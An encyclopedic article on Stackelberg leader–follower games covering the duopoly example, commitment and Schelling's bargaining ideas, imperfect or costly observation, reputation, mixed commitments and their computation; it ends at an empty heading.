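# Stackelberg leadership and commitment as power over an agent that best-responds

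## Leader–follower games and the advantage of moving first

A leader–follower game is a model in which one agent, the leader, fixes its behaviour first, and another, the follower, observes this and picks whatever is best for itself. Economists usually call it a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it to analyse markets with very few sellers in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (first published in English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*).

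The best-known result about these games is that the leader can benefit from moving first. By committing to an action it cannot reverse, the leader changes which choice is best for the follower, and the follower makes that choice out of self-interest. The leader does this without force or deception, and without changing what the follower wants. Computer scientists have since extended the model from markets to security, where a guard force leads and an attacker follows.

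### Players, payoffs and best responses

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. In the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player "for whatever reason", so it may stand for money, safety or pleasure at seeing someone else do well. When chance affects the outcome, players compare expected payoffs, calculated by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theory normally assumes that players are rational, meaning that each picks the option with the highest expected payoff given what it expects the others to do, and that they know this about one another.

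An agent's best response is a choice that maximizes its expected payoff, given what the other agent does. If the leader plays x and the follower plays y, the follower's payoff is u₂(x, y), and its best responses to x are the values of y that maximize u₂(x, y). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the usual notation BR₂ for the set of best responses, which can have several members because choices can tie. One strategy dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and a rational player never uses a dominated strategy.

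A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is the standard prediction when players choose without seeing each other's choice, which makes it the benchmark for play without commitment. A game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium can be worse for both players than another possible outcome.

Game theorists use backward induction to analyze games in which one player moves after seeing what the other has done. They first work out the last mover's best choice in every situation it might face, then find the earlier mover's best choice given those responses. In a leader–follower game, this means finding the follower's best response BR₂(x) to each leader strategy x, then finding the x that maximizes the leader's payoff u₁(x, BR₂(x)). The leader therefore accounts for how the follower's strategy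 y changes with x, whereas in a Nash equilibrium the leader's strategy only has to be best against a fixed y.

### Stackelberg's two firms

Two firms sell an identical product. Each decides how much to produce, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. Production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its output multiplied by the price. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot studied this kind of competition in 1838, with neither firm moving first.

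If firm 1 produces q₁ units and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 2's profit is q₂ × (12 − q₁ − q₂). This is zero when firm 2 produces nothing and when it produces 12 − q₁, which drives the price to zero. Profit rises and falls symmetrically between those two outputs, so it peaks halfway, at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. Firm 2 therefore maximizes its profit by producing one unit less for every two that firm 1 adds. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, derive the same rule for retailers who buy from a wholesaler, and call it by its usual name, a reaction function.

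If the firms choose simultaneously, both must be on their reaction functions, which happens only when each produces 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now let firm 1 choose first, in full view of firm 2. Firm 1 can work out that firm 2 will produce (12 − q₁)/2, and when it puts that quantity into the price, the price comes to (12 − q₁)/2 as well. Its own profit is therefore q₁ × (12 − q₁)/2, another symmetrical hump, which starts at 0, returns to zero at 12 and peaks at 6. The leader produces 6, the follower answers with 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. The alternatives on either side are worse for the leader:

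| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The pattern also holds for numbers other than 12. *Algorithmic game theory* (2025), a set of slides for a University of Pisa course, solves the case in which the price is T minus total output and each unit costs c to make. The leader produces (T − c)/2 and the follower produces (T − c)/4. It follows that the leader always earns one-eighth more than it would if both firms chose simultaneously, while the follower earns seven-sixteenths less.

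The follower produces 3 units instead of the 4 it would have produced under simultaneous choice, because 3 is now its most profitable output. With the leader's 6 units already on the market, producing 4 would bring the price down to 2 and earn the follower 8, whereas producing 3 earns it 9. Matching the leader's 6 would earn it nothing. The follower can still choose any output it could before, but the leader's move has changed how much each one earns.

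The follower might threaten beforehand to produce 4 units whatever the leader does. A leader who believed this would also produce 4, its best response to 4, and the follower would earn 16 again. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium of the game with a leader, because neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. But backward induction rules out the threat, because once the leader has produced 6, carrying it out would reduce the follower's profit by one unit, and a rational follower would not do it. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it survives this test at every point of the game. The economist Eric Maskin has remarked that von Stackelberg's model anticipated this concept by many years.

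The leader would like to change its output once the follower has settled on 3 units. Its best response would then be 4.5 units, which would earn it 20.25 instead of 18. But if the leader were free to cut back afterwards, the follower would expect the cut and produce more than 3, and the two firms would be back at 4 units each. The leader's extra profit therefore depends on its being unable to cut its output later.

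The leader's advantage depends equally on the follower being able to observe the leader's output. If it cannot, the game reverts to simultaneous choice, even if the leader moved earlier. In this market, the follower would earn 16 instead of 9 if it could not observe the leader's output and the leader knew this. The Yale University lecture *Backward induction*, from Open Yale Courses, works through the same duopoly and attributes the first-mover advantage to commitment and information rather than timing itself. It adds that many games have no such advantage; for instance, when firms set prices instead of quantities, it can be better to go second.

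Stackelberg was less confident than later textbook writers that two firms would settle into the roles of leader and follower. Triffin describes his reasoning in *Monopolistic Competition and General Equilibrium Theory* (1940), an early account in English. Each seller can either adapt to its rival's output or set its own and let the rival adapt. The market is stable only if one prefers to lead and the other to follow. More often both want the same role, and then "each tries to bend the other to his own will", bluffing that it will hold its position whatever happens. In the example, leading pays 18 and following pays 9, so both firms want to lead. If both try to lead and each produces 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything. Stackelberg thought that one firm would eventually submit, though economic theory could not predict which, and that the loser would later "make a new attempt to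 regain market dominance" (quoted by Wako and Ohta). He looked to the state to provide stability, and his last chapter includes a section on fascist corporative markets.

Most later work avoids the struggle for leadership by assuming who moves first. This is a large assumption because, as Wako and Ohta point out, a firm must do something irrevocable, such as building a plant or accumulating stock, to keep its rival in the follower's position.

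### A game with two rows and two columns

Some features of leadership are easier to see in a game with fewer options than the duopoly, which has a continuous range of outputs. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a game in which the leader picks a row, U or D, and the follower picks a column, L or R. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | L | R |
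|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

For the leader, U dominates D. It gives the leader 1 instead of 0 if the follower plays L, and 3 instead of 2 if the follower plays R. The follower has no dominant choice, since its best response is L to U and R to D. If the two choose simultaneously, the follower can work out that a rational leader will play U, and so it plays L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (U, L), where each player gets 1.

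Suppose instead that the leader can bind itself to a row and show the follower that it has done so. By backward induction, the follower plays L after U, which gives the leader 1, and R after D, which gives the leader 2. The leader therefore commits to D, the row it would never choose in simultaneous play. D gives the leader 1 unit less than U in either column, but committing to D moves the follower from L to R, which is worth 2 units to the leader in either row. The follower still gets 1, so this leader, unlike the one in the duopoly, gains without making the follower worse off.

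The leader cannot get the same result by announcing that it will play D. Conitzer explains that the leader would then switch to U, which gives it one more unit whichever column the follower has chosen. The follower foresees this and plays L. The follower also cannot use the announcement to tell whether a leader will really play D, because a leader who intends to play U has every reason to make the same announcement. If the follower believed it and played R, that leader would get 3. Conitzer's model therefore requires that the commitment be irreversible and that the follower see it before choosing. A leader who irreversibly commits to D without the follower seeing it does worse than with no commitment, because the follower still expects U and plays L, so the leader gets 0.

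Turocy and von Stengel give a commercial version of the problem. An internet provider chooses between high and low quality of service, and a customer decides whether to buy. Low quality is cheaper to supply, so it dominates for the provider. The customer wants only high quality but expects low, and so does not buy, and each side gets 1. If the provider delivered high quality and the customer bought, each would get 2. Turocy and von Stengel observe that promising high quality achieves nothing, since the provider would be tempted to renege once the customer had signed. They then add a clause that lets a dissatisfied customer cancel. The provider no longer earns extra profit by giving low quality to a customer who has bought, so a sale at high quality becomes a Nash equilibrium, alongside the old one in which the customer does not buy.

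### Mixed strategies

So far each player has picked a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses a probability for each action and lets a random device pick among them. Matching pennies is the classic example of why a player would do this. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. For any pair of pure strategies, one player would do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In its only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability one half. A player who moves first with a pure choice that the opponent can see is certain to lose.

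In Conitzer's game, the leader gains from a pure commitment and would gain more by committing to probabilities that the follower knows. Garrido-Merchán uses the same game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, which changes nobody's best response, but mistakenly says that a leader restricted to deterministic choices gets none of the benefit. With those payoffs, the leader gets 2 in simultaneous play and 3 from a pure commitment to its dominated row, the same one-unit gain as in Conitzer's version.

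The leader in a model like this can be said to have power because it determines the follower's choice by setting what the follower responds to. The leading firm can make its rival produce any output from 0 to 6 by setting its own output between 12 and 0. In Conitzer's game, the leader can get the follower to choose either column by committing to the matching row.

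## What makes a move a commitment

A commitment must restrict the leader's later behaviour, and the follower must know of the restriction before choosing, as in Conitzer's two-by-two game. In practice, either condition may hold only in part, and the leader can then lose some or all of its advantage.

### Binding oneself

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of how bargainers bind themselves. It describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's limit, so merely insisting on $16,000 is unconvincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 including the forfeit, so the buyer would do better to walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, they must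 sell for $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic involves no deception, and if it works the bet costs the buyer nothing.

The seller can undermine the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and adding that otherwise the house will go for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Schelling notes that bets with many people would be harder to cancel, because the seller would have to reach them all. The strength of this kind of commitment therefore depends on how hard it is to undo.

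A rational agent never gains by giving up an option in a decision that affects nobody else, because it could just leave the option unused. In bargaining, giving up an option can help because the other side responds to the options that remain. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, rather than from the book itself.

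Qualities that are normally weaknesses can therefore help a bargainer. Union officials who have persuaded their members that management can afford $2 may be unable to accept $1.60 without losing their posts, and management knows it. A government can hold out more firmly in trade talks if its legislature has fixed the negotiating position by law and will not reconvene in time to change it. A driver who is visibly going too fast to stop forces the other driver to give way. In each case, the committed party leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid deadlock or a collision. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who could still have prevented an accident.

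A commitment fails as a tactic if the other side does not learn of it in time. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each able to make a final offer that binds once signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, they may be stuck with incompatible demands and no sale, which is the danger in any race to commit. Someone who cannot receive messages may have an advantage, since news of the other side's commitment cannot deter them from making their own.

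### Announcements, warnings, threats and promises

Announcing a plan does not usually commit anyone to it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling argues that talk cannot replace moves, because a move brings visible losses or risks, or removes later options. The exception is a society where everyone treats certain words, such as "cross my heart", as absolutely binding, so that the first bargainer to say them would win.

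Schelling also describes the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. However, only the commitment has to come first, and the action itself can come last. In Stackelberg's duopoly, suppose that firm 1 still produces first, but firm 2 has already bound itself to a rule that firm 1 knows. Firm 2 will produce 5 units if firm 1 produces at most 1, and otherwise it will produce 12, driving the price to zero. Firm 1 now does best by producing 1 unit, which earns it 6 and firm 2 30. Without the rule, firm 1 would have earned 18 and firm 2 would have earned 9. Firm 2 is the leader even though it produces second, because it fixed its behaviour first.

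Firm 2's rule contains what Schelling calls a threat, a declaration that one will do something in certain circumstances even though one would then prefer not to. Flooding the market would leave firm 2 with no profit, so firm 1 has reason to believe the threat only if firm 2 has bound itself. Schelling calls the statement a warning if the speaker would want to carry out the action anyway. Telling trespassers that one will call the police is normally a warning, whereas telling them that one will shoot is a threat. A warning may still be hard to get across, but it only informs the listener of incentives the speaker already has.

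Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, defines a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the other side acts as one wishes. Promises have the same difficulty as threats, because once the other side has complied, the promiser may prefer to withhold the benefits. They also tend to require more resources than threats, because, as *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out, a successful promise has to be carried out and a successful threat never is. For the same reason, Schelling argues, a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

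Some threats work only with a promise. In one of Schelling's examples, a gunman with six bullets holds up twenty men. They could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six men, and a firm threat to do so might make him surrender. But he has little reason to surrender if he expects them to kill him afterwards, so they must also be able to commit to sparing him. He can deter them by committing to shoot whoever moves first, unless they find a way to move together.

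### Conditional commitment in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. In this version, the leader chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the dominant choice for both players, so they get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. An unconditional commitment does not help the leader. If it commits to cooperating with probability p, the follower still defects, and the leader's expected payoff is 1 − p, which falls to 0 if it always cooperates. The leader's best unconditional commitment is therefore to defect, as it would have done anyway.

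The leader does better by committing to cooperate if and only if the follower does. The follower then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperation is its best response, and the leader's payoff rises from 1 to 3. In Schelling's terms, this rule combines a promise with a warning. The warning is that the leader will defect against a defector, which it would want to do anyway. The leader has to bind itself only to the promise to reward cooperation, because it could get 5 by defecting once the follower has cooperated.

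This solution requires the leader to learn the follower's choice before acting. If both players act at the same time, each can instead make its commitment depend on the other's, but the two commitments then refer to each other. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that such commitments can be infinitely long, and that the players may have to reveal their strategies or even their source code. They propose a simpler procedure for software agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The software environment enforces the plan only if every agent accepts it, so the agents need no means of binding themselves. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma under this procedure.

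### When the follower may misread the move

So far the follower has always had a clear view of the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens if the follower may misread it, and concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which the leader again chooses the row:

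| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C dominates S for the leader, and the follower always wants to match the leader's choice. If they choose simultaneously, both play C and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is correct 99% of the time. If the leader were certain to play S in equilibrium, the follower would play S even after a signal of C, since the signal could only be a mistake. The leader could then switch to C and get 6, so this cannot be an equilibrium. If the leader is certain to play C, the follower ignores the signal and plays C, and the leader has no reason to change. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is therefore for both to play C, as if the follower had seen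 nothing. The same argument applies to any chance of error above zero, however small.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for the mixed equilibria of a very similar game, and these fit Bagwell's payoffs too. With a signal that is 99% accurate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and after a signal of C it plays S about 49% of the time.

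This works because the follower can no longer dismiss a signal of C as an error. The signal is equally likely to come from a leader who played C and from one who played S and was misread. The follower is therefore indifferent between its two choices, and it randomizes at the rate that makes S and C equally good for the leader. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99, almost the same as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. Even at 75%, the leader gets 4.5, compared with 4 in simultaneous play.

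Noise therefore makes the outcome of Bagwell's example harder to predict, without abolishing the leader's advantage. The example also has a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and the result favours the equilibrium close to Stackelberg's. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) studied a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all allow the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in games with more players, small noise typically leaves at least one of the original subgame perfect outcomes approximately intact.

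The type of imperfection in the follower's observation also matters. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider a follower who sees the leader's move exactly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. In their example, the leader gets 6 in simultaneous play, and 7 if it makes the Stackelberg move and the follower responds as hoped. If the follower expects the Stackelberg move but the leader deviates, the leader gets 10 if the follower doesn't see the deviation and 6 if it does. Deviating therefore gives the leader 10 − 4p on average, which is no better than 7 once p reaches three-quarters. Above that level, there is an equilibrium in which the leader always makes the Stackelberg move. A follower who sometimes sees nothing can thus harm the leader less than one who very occasionally misreads the move, because the first follower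 has no reason to doubt what it does see.

### When looking is costly

A follower may also have to pay to see what the leader has done. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's duopoly, even a small cost of looking gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not look at all. A follower who is already certain of the leader's move learns nothing by looking, so it will not pay to look. The leader then has no reason to make a move that is worthwhile only if the follower sees it. In the duopoly, both firms would go back to producing 4 units.

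This reasoning requires the follower to be completely certain about a leader's move it has not seen, which Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider unrealistic. A follower with any doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs can gain by looking, and the leader may then gain by committing. Morgan and Várdy's own results support this objection. When they replace perfect rationality with quantal response, a model in which players choose better options more often but not always, commitment regains its value.

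*The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares two kinds of competition that differ in what the follower can pay to observe. When the follower can observe only how much effort the leader made, commitment loses all its value, however small the cost of observing. When it can observe how effective that effort was, commitment keeps its full value as long as that cost is small enough. A likely reason is that the follower can predict the leader's effort but not its effectiveness, so it has something to learn only in the second case.

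### Samples and partly visible actions

Mixed commitments are particularly hard to observe, because an action does not reveal the probability with which the leader chose it. Even a follower who has watched the leader many times can only estimate that probability. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) shows that a commitment that would be best if the follower knew the probabilities exactly can do very badly for the leader when the follower has to estimate them.

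In the simplest example, the leader takes a certain action with probability p. The follower responds as the leader wants if it believes p is at most one-half, and does the opposite if it believes p is higher. The leader gets p in the first case and loses p in the second. If the follower knew p, the leader would choose exactly one-half and get 0.5. If the follower has to estimate p from an odd number of observations, its estimate is too high half of the time, and the same choice gives the leader an average payoff of 0. Even a very long record does not help, because the slightest overestimate changes the follower's response.

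The leader can avoid this problem by staying away from the point at which the follower switches. If the leader chooses a p of 0.4 and the follower sees 100 actions, the estimate exceeds one-half less than 2% of the time, and the leader gets about 0.39. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that adjustments of this kind bring the leader close to its ideal payoff in general, if the follower has enough observations. They also find that the leader gains little in the long run by misleading the follower, because any gain above the ideal payoff shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations. The leader needs no adjustment when the best commitment is a pure strategy, or when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

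In other cases, the follower can see some parts of the leader's behaviour perfectly and others not at all, as when a bank's customers can see the guard at the door but not the one in the back room. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, models this by sorting the leader's actions into groups. The follower can tell which group an action belongs to, but not which action in the group the leader took. The leader can therefore commit to how often it uses each group, but within a group it will choose whatever is best for itself.

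Conitzer's example has four leader actions:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, the follower answers with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can mix a and b equally, which makes A a best response and gives the leader 6.5. If the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d, a commitment to b is worthless because the leader would secretly play a. The leader's best option is then to play a and d half the time each, while the follower divides its choices equally between A and B. This gives the leader 3.5.

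The leader's payoff need not rise smoothly as its actions become more visible. Conitzer constructs games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the leader gets almost 1 if the follower can distinguish all the leader's actions, but almost 0 if the follower confuses even two of them. In other games, the leader gets 0 if the follower can't distinguish any of its actions, but almost 1 once the follower can distinguish two groups of them. These are extreme cases, but in Conitzer's simulations of randomly generated games, most of the value of commitment also came from going from one distinguishable group to two.

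Partial commitment can leave the leader worse off than no commitment. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions, such as a range of outputs. If the ranges do not overlap and together cover every possible output, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs with no commitment and with full commitment. With other arrangements, the leader may get less than its lowest payoff without commitment.

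### Reputation and steady play

Many leaders have no formal way to bind themselves, and their followers judge them by what they have done before. Schelling calls the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. A union that bargains with many employers can argue that giving way to one would weaken it against the others, an argument that is not open to an employer that deals with no other union. The pledge also requires publicity, since nobody can hold the union to a demand if the demand or the final settlement is secret.

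In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine worked out how much a reputation can be worth. One long-lived player faces a series of followers, each of whom plays once and knows the full history. The followers think this player is probably an ordinary one that pursues its own payoff, but with a small probability is a stubborn type that always takes the same action. An ordinary player can then build a reputation by imitating the stubborn type.

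Bagwell's payoffs, without the noise, show how this works. Suppose the followers initially see a 1% chance that the leader is a stubborn type that always plays S. A follower plays C only if it thinks the leader is at most 50% likely to play S. If the leader plays S anyway, the probability that it is the stubborn type at least doubles, because the stubborn type was certain to play S and the follower had put the overall chance of S at 50% or less. Six doublings raise the probability from 1% to 64%, after which every follower expects S and plays S too. An ordinary leader that always plays S therefore gets 3 instead of 5 in at most six rounds, and over 1,000 rounds it averages at least 4.988. No equilibrium can give it less, because it can always imitate the stubborn type.

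More generally, suppose that followers respond as the leader wishes whenever they think the chosen action more than π likely, and that they initially give the stubborn type probability μ. They then respond differently in at most ln μ / ln π rounds. This bound does not depend on how long the game lasts, so a patient leader loses little compared with a formal commitment. An impatient leader may not find the early losses worth bearing. The argument also assumes that each follower plays only once and so has no reason to resist now in the hope of better treatment later.

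The leader can get a similar result from a follower that has no beliefs about the leader's type and learns from experience. Computer scientists measure such a follower's performance by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the single best action throughout. If the follower uses a no-regret method, its average regret per round approaches zero over time, whatever the leader does.

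If the leader plays S in every round of Bagwell's game, the follower loses 1 each time it plays C. A follower whose total regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds has therefore played C 100 times, and the leader has averaged 4.98 per round. The leader achieves this without binding itself to anything, and the follower doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs or intentions. The same approach works with mixed strategies, as long as the leader chooses probabilities that make the response it wants strictly better for the follower than any other.

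In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan prove that, under mild assumptions, a leader can secure at least roughly its Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret follower. If the follower has more than two actions, the leader can get more against some common learning methods by changing its behaviour over time. The follower can limit the leader to at most its Stackelberg payoff in the long run by using a method that meets a stricter standard, called no swap regret. This means that the follower could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another.

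## How much commitment is worth to the leader

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the leader gets a payoff of 1 without commitment and 2 by committing to action D. It can get more than 2 by committing to play each action with a chosen probability.

### Committing to probabilities

The game again, with the leader choosing the row and its payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
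| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the leader commits to playing U with probability p and D with probability 1 − p, and the follower knows p but not which row will come up. The follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response when p is at most one-half. If the follower plays R, the leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which rises with p. The leader's best choice is therefore one-half, the highest p at which the follower will still play R, and it gives the leader an expected payoff of 2.5. If p is any higher, the follower plays L and the leader expects only p.

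If the leader commits to D for certain, the follower gets 1 from R and 0 from L, which is more incentive than it needs to play R. The leader can therefore play U, the row it prefers, half the time. At exactly one-half the follower is indifferent, and the figure of 2.5 assumes that it then picks R. A leader that doesn't want to rely on this assumption can play U with probability p = 0.49 and get 2.49.

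A mixed commitment differs from choosing at random which row to commit to because, as Conitzer explains, in the second case the follower sees the chosen row before it moves. If the leader tossed a coin and then openly committed to U or D, the follower would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 1.5. Such a lottery can't beat the best pure commitment, because its payoff is an average of the pure commitments' payoffs. With a mixed commitment, the follower has to pick one column against both rows, so the leader gets 3 whenever U comes up. The leader must publish the probabilities, hide the draw and abide by it, even though it would always rather play U.

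### Comparison with equilibrium play

In a finite two-player game, the power to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves this by showing that the leader's payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in the correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game, which include all the Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and each player does best by following the advice if the other does too.

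The game of chicken shows the difference. Conitzer, Korzhyk and Letchford include a version in their lecture slides *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions for Security*:

| | Dodge | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Dodge** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other dodges. In the third, each driver dodges 80% of the time and gets −0.2 on average. A traffic light that lets one driver through at a time, with equal chances, is a correlated equilibrium in which each driver averages 0. A leader that can commit goes straight and gets 1, as much as in its best equilibrium. Commitment also removes the uncertainty about which equilibrium the drivers will end up in.

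If the follower always has a unique best response, the leader can do at least as well by committing as in any Nash equilibrium. It can commit to its own strategy from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is the only best response to this, so the follower plays it and the leader gets its equilibrium payoff. Some other commitment may give the leader more.

Ties between the follower's actions make the proof harder. In a mixed equilibrium, the follower randomizes over actions that are equally good for it. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, but a follower that has seen the commitment might pick the one that is worst for the leader. The leader can usually avoid this by shifting its probabilities slightly, so that the tied action it prefers becomes the follower's only best response.

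The shift doesn't work if two actions always give the follower the same payoff. Suppose the follower gets 0 whatever happens, while the leader gets 1 if the follower plays R and 0 if it plays L. No commitment can influence this follower, and the leader may get anything from 0 to 1. For such games, von Stengel and Zamir compare ranges of payoffs and show that the leader's range with commitment is never worse than its range without it.

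*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives an easier proof for a follower that breaks ties in the leader's favour. The proof uses linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The unknowns here are the probabilities with which the mediator picks each cell of the table. In the two-by-two game, these are UL, UR, DL and DR, and the leader's expected payoff is UL + 3UR + 2DR.

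In a correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by ignoring the mediator's advice. For the follower, this means that the probability of UL must be at least that of DL, and the probability of DR at least that of UR. The leader would always gain by playing U when advised to play D, so the mediator can never advise D, and DL and DR must have probability zero. UR must then have probability zero too, so the players always play UL and the leader gets 1.

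A committed leader cannot ignore the advice, so the leader's constraints disappear. Removing constraints can never lower the maximum, and in this game it raises the leader's payoff to 2.5, with UR and DR each occurring with probability one-half.

Committing to a joint lottery over its own action and its advice to the follower gets the leader no more than an ordinary mixed commitment would. If the advice varies, the leader's payoff is an average of its payoffs after each piece of advice. It does at least as well by always giving the advice with the highest payoff and playing the mix of actions that went with it. Advice that never varies gives the follower no information, so this is the same as an ordinary mixed commitment.

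Most of these conclusions fail with three or more players. The followers then play a game among themselves, and the leader can benefit from advising them privately. In an example from *Security Games* (Korzhyk 2013), the leader is a wildlife manager and the followers are a lion and a photographer. The manager wants the lion to come out to one of two open spots, but the lion wants to avoid people. The photographer will leave home only if the chance of finding the lion is at least even.

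If the manager commits to one spot, the lion can safely use only the other. The photographer knows this and will go there too if the lion comes out more than half the time. If the manager mixes between the spots without advising anyone, the lion risks an encounter at either and stays hidden. The manager does best by choosing a spot with a coin toss and privately sending the lion to the other. The photographer then has no better than an even chance of picking the lion's spot and stays at home, so the lion always comes out.

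### Computing the best commitment

For each follower action, the standard two-player algorithm computes the highest payoff the leader can get from a commitment that makes that action a best response, assuming the follower then takes it. Each of these problems is a linear program, and the leader uses the solution that gives it the highest payoff.

The two-by-two game needs two programs. For L, the leader maximizes p subject to p being at least 1 − p, and gets 1 by playing U for certain. For R, the leader maximizes 2 + p subject to 1 − p being at least p, and gets 2.5 at a p of one-half. The leader therefore commits to a p of one-half. If no available commitment makes a follower action a best response, that action is not inducible. Its program has no solution, and the leader can ignore it.

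A follower with 50 actions requires 50 linear programs, which is manageable because computers can solve each one in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying mixed strategies one by one would be impractical. A leader with ten actions has more than four trillion ways to divide the probability among them in steps of one percentage point, and the best commitment might still fall between the steps.

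Conitzer and Korzhyk's proof also gives an alternative algorithm, which merges all the programs into one. Korzhyk compared the two algorithms on games from 16 families, with 50 actions per player. The merged program was generally faster, except on random zero-sum games, but early tests suggested that it might lose this advantage in larger games.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is harder than solving the leader's problem, because both players' strategies have to be best responses, while in the leader's problem only the follower's does. Finding any one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The best-known method, the Lemke–Howson algorithm, takes exponential time on some games. Finding the equilibrium that is best for a particular player is NP-hard, meaning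 it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The leader loses its computational advantage when it doesn't know the follower's payoffs. If the follower may be any of ten types, each with its own payoffs and five possible actions, the leader must choose one commitment to use against all ten. Each type may respond differently, so there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations of responses to consider, and each additional type multiplies that number by five. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) shows that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. In many versions, even finding an approximately optimal commitment is hard.

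### Measuring the gain

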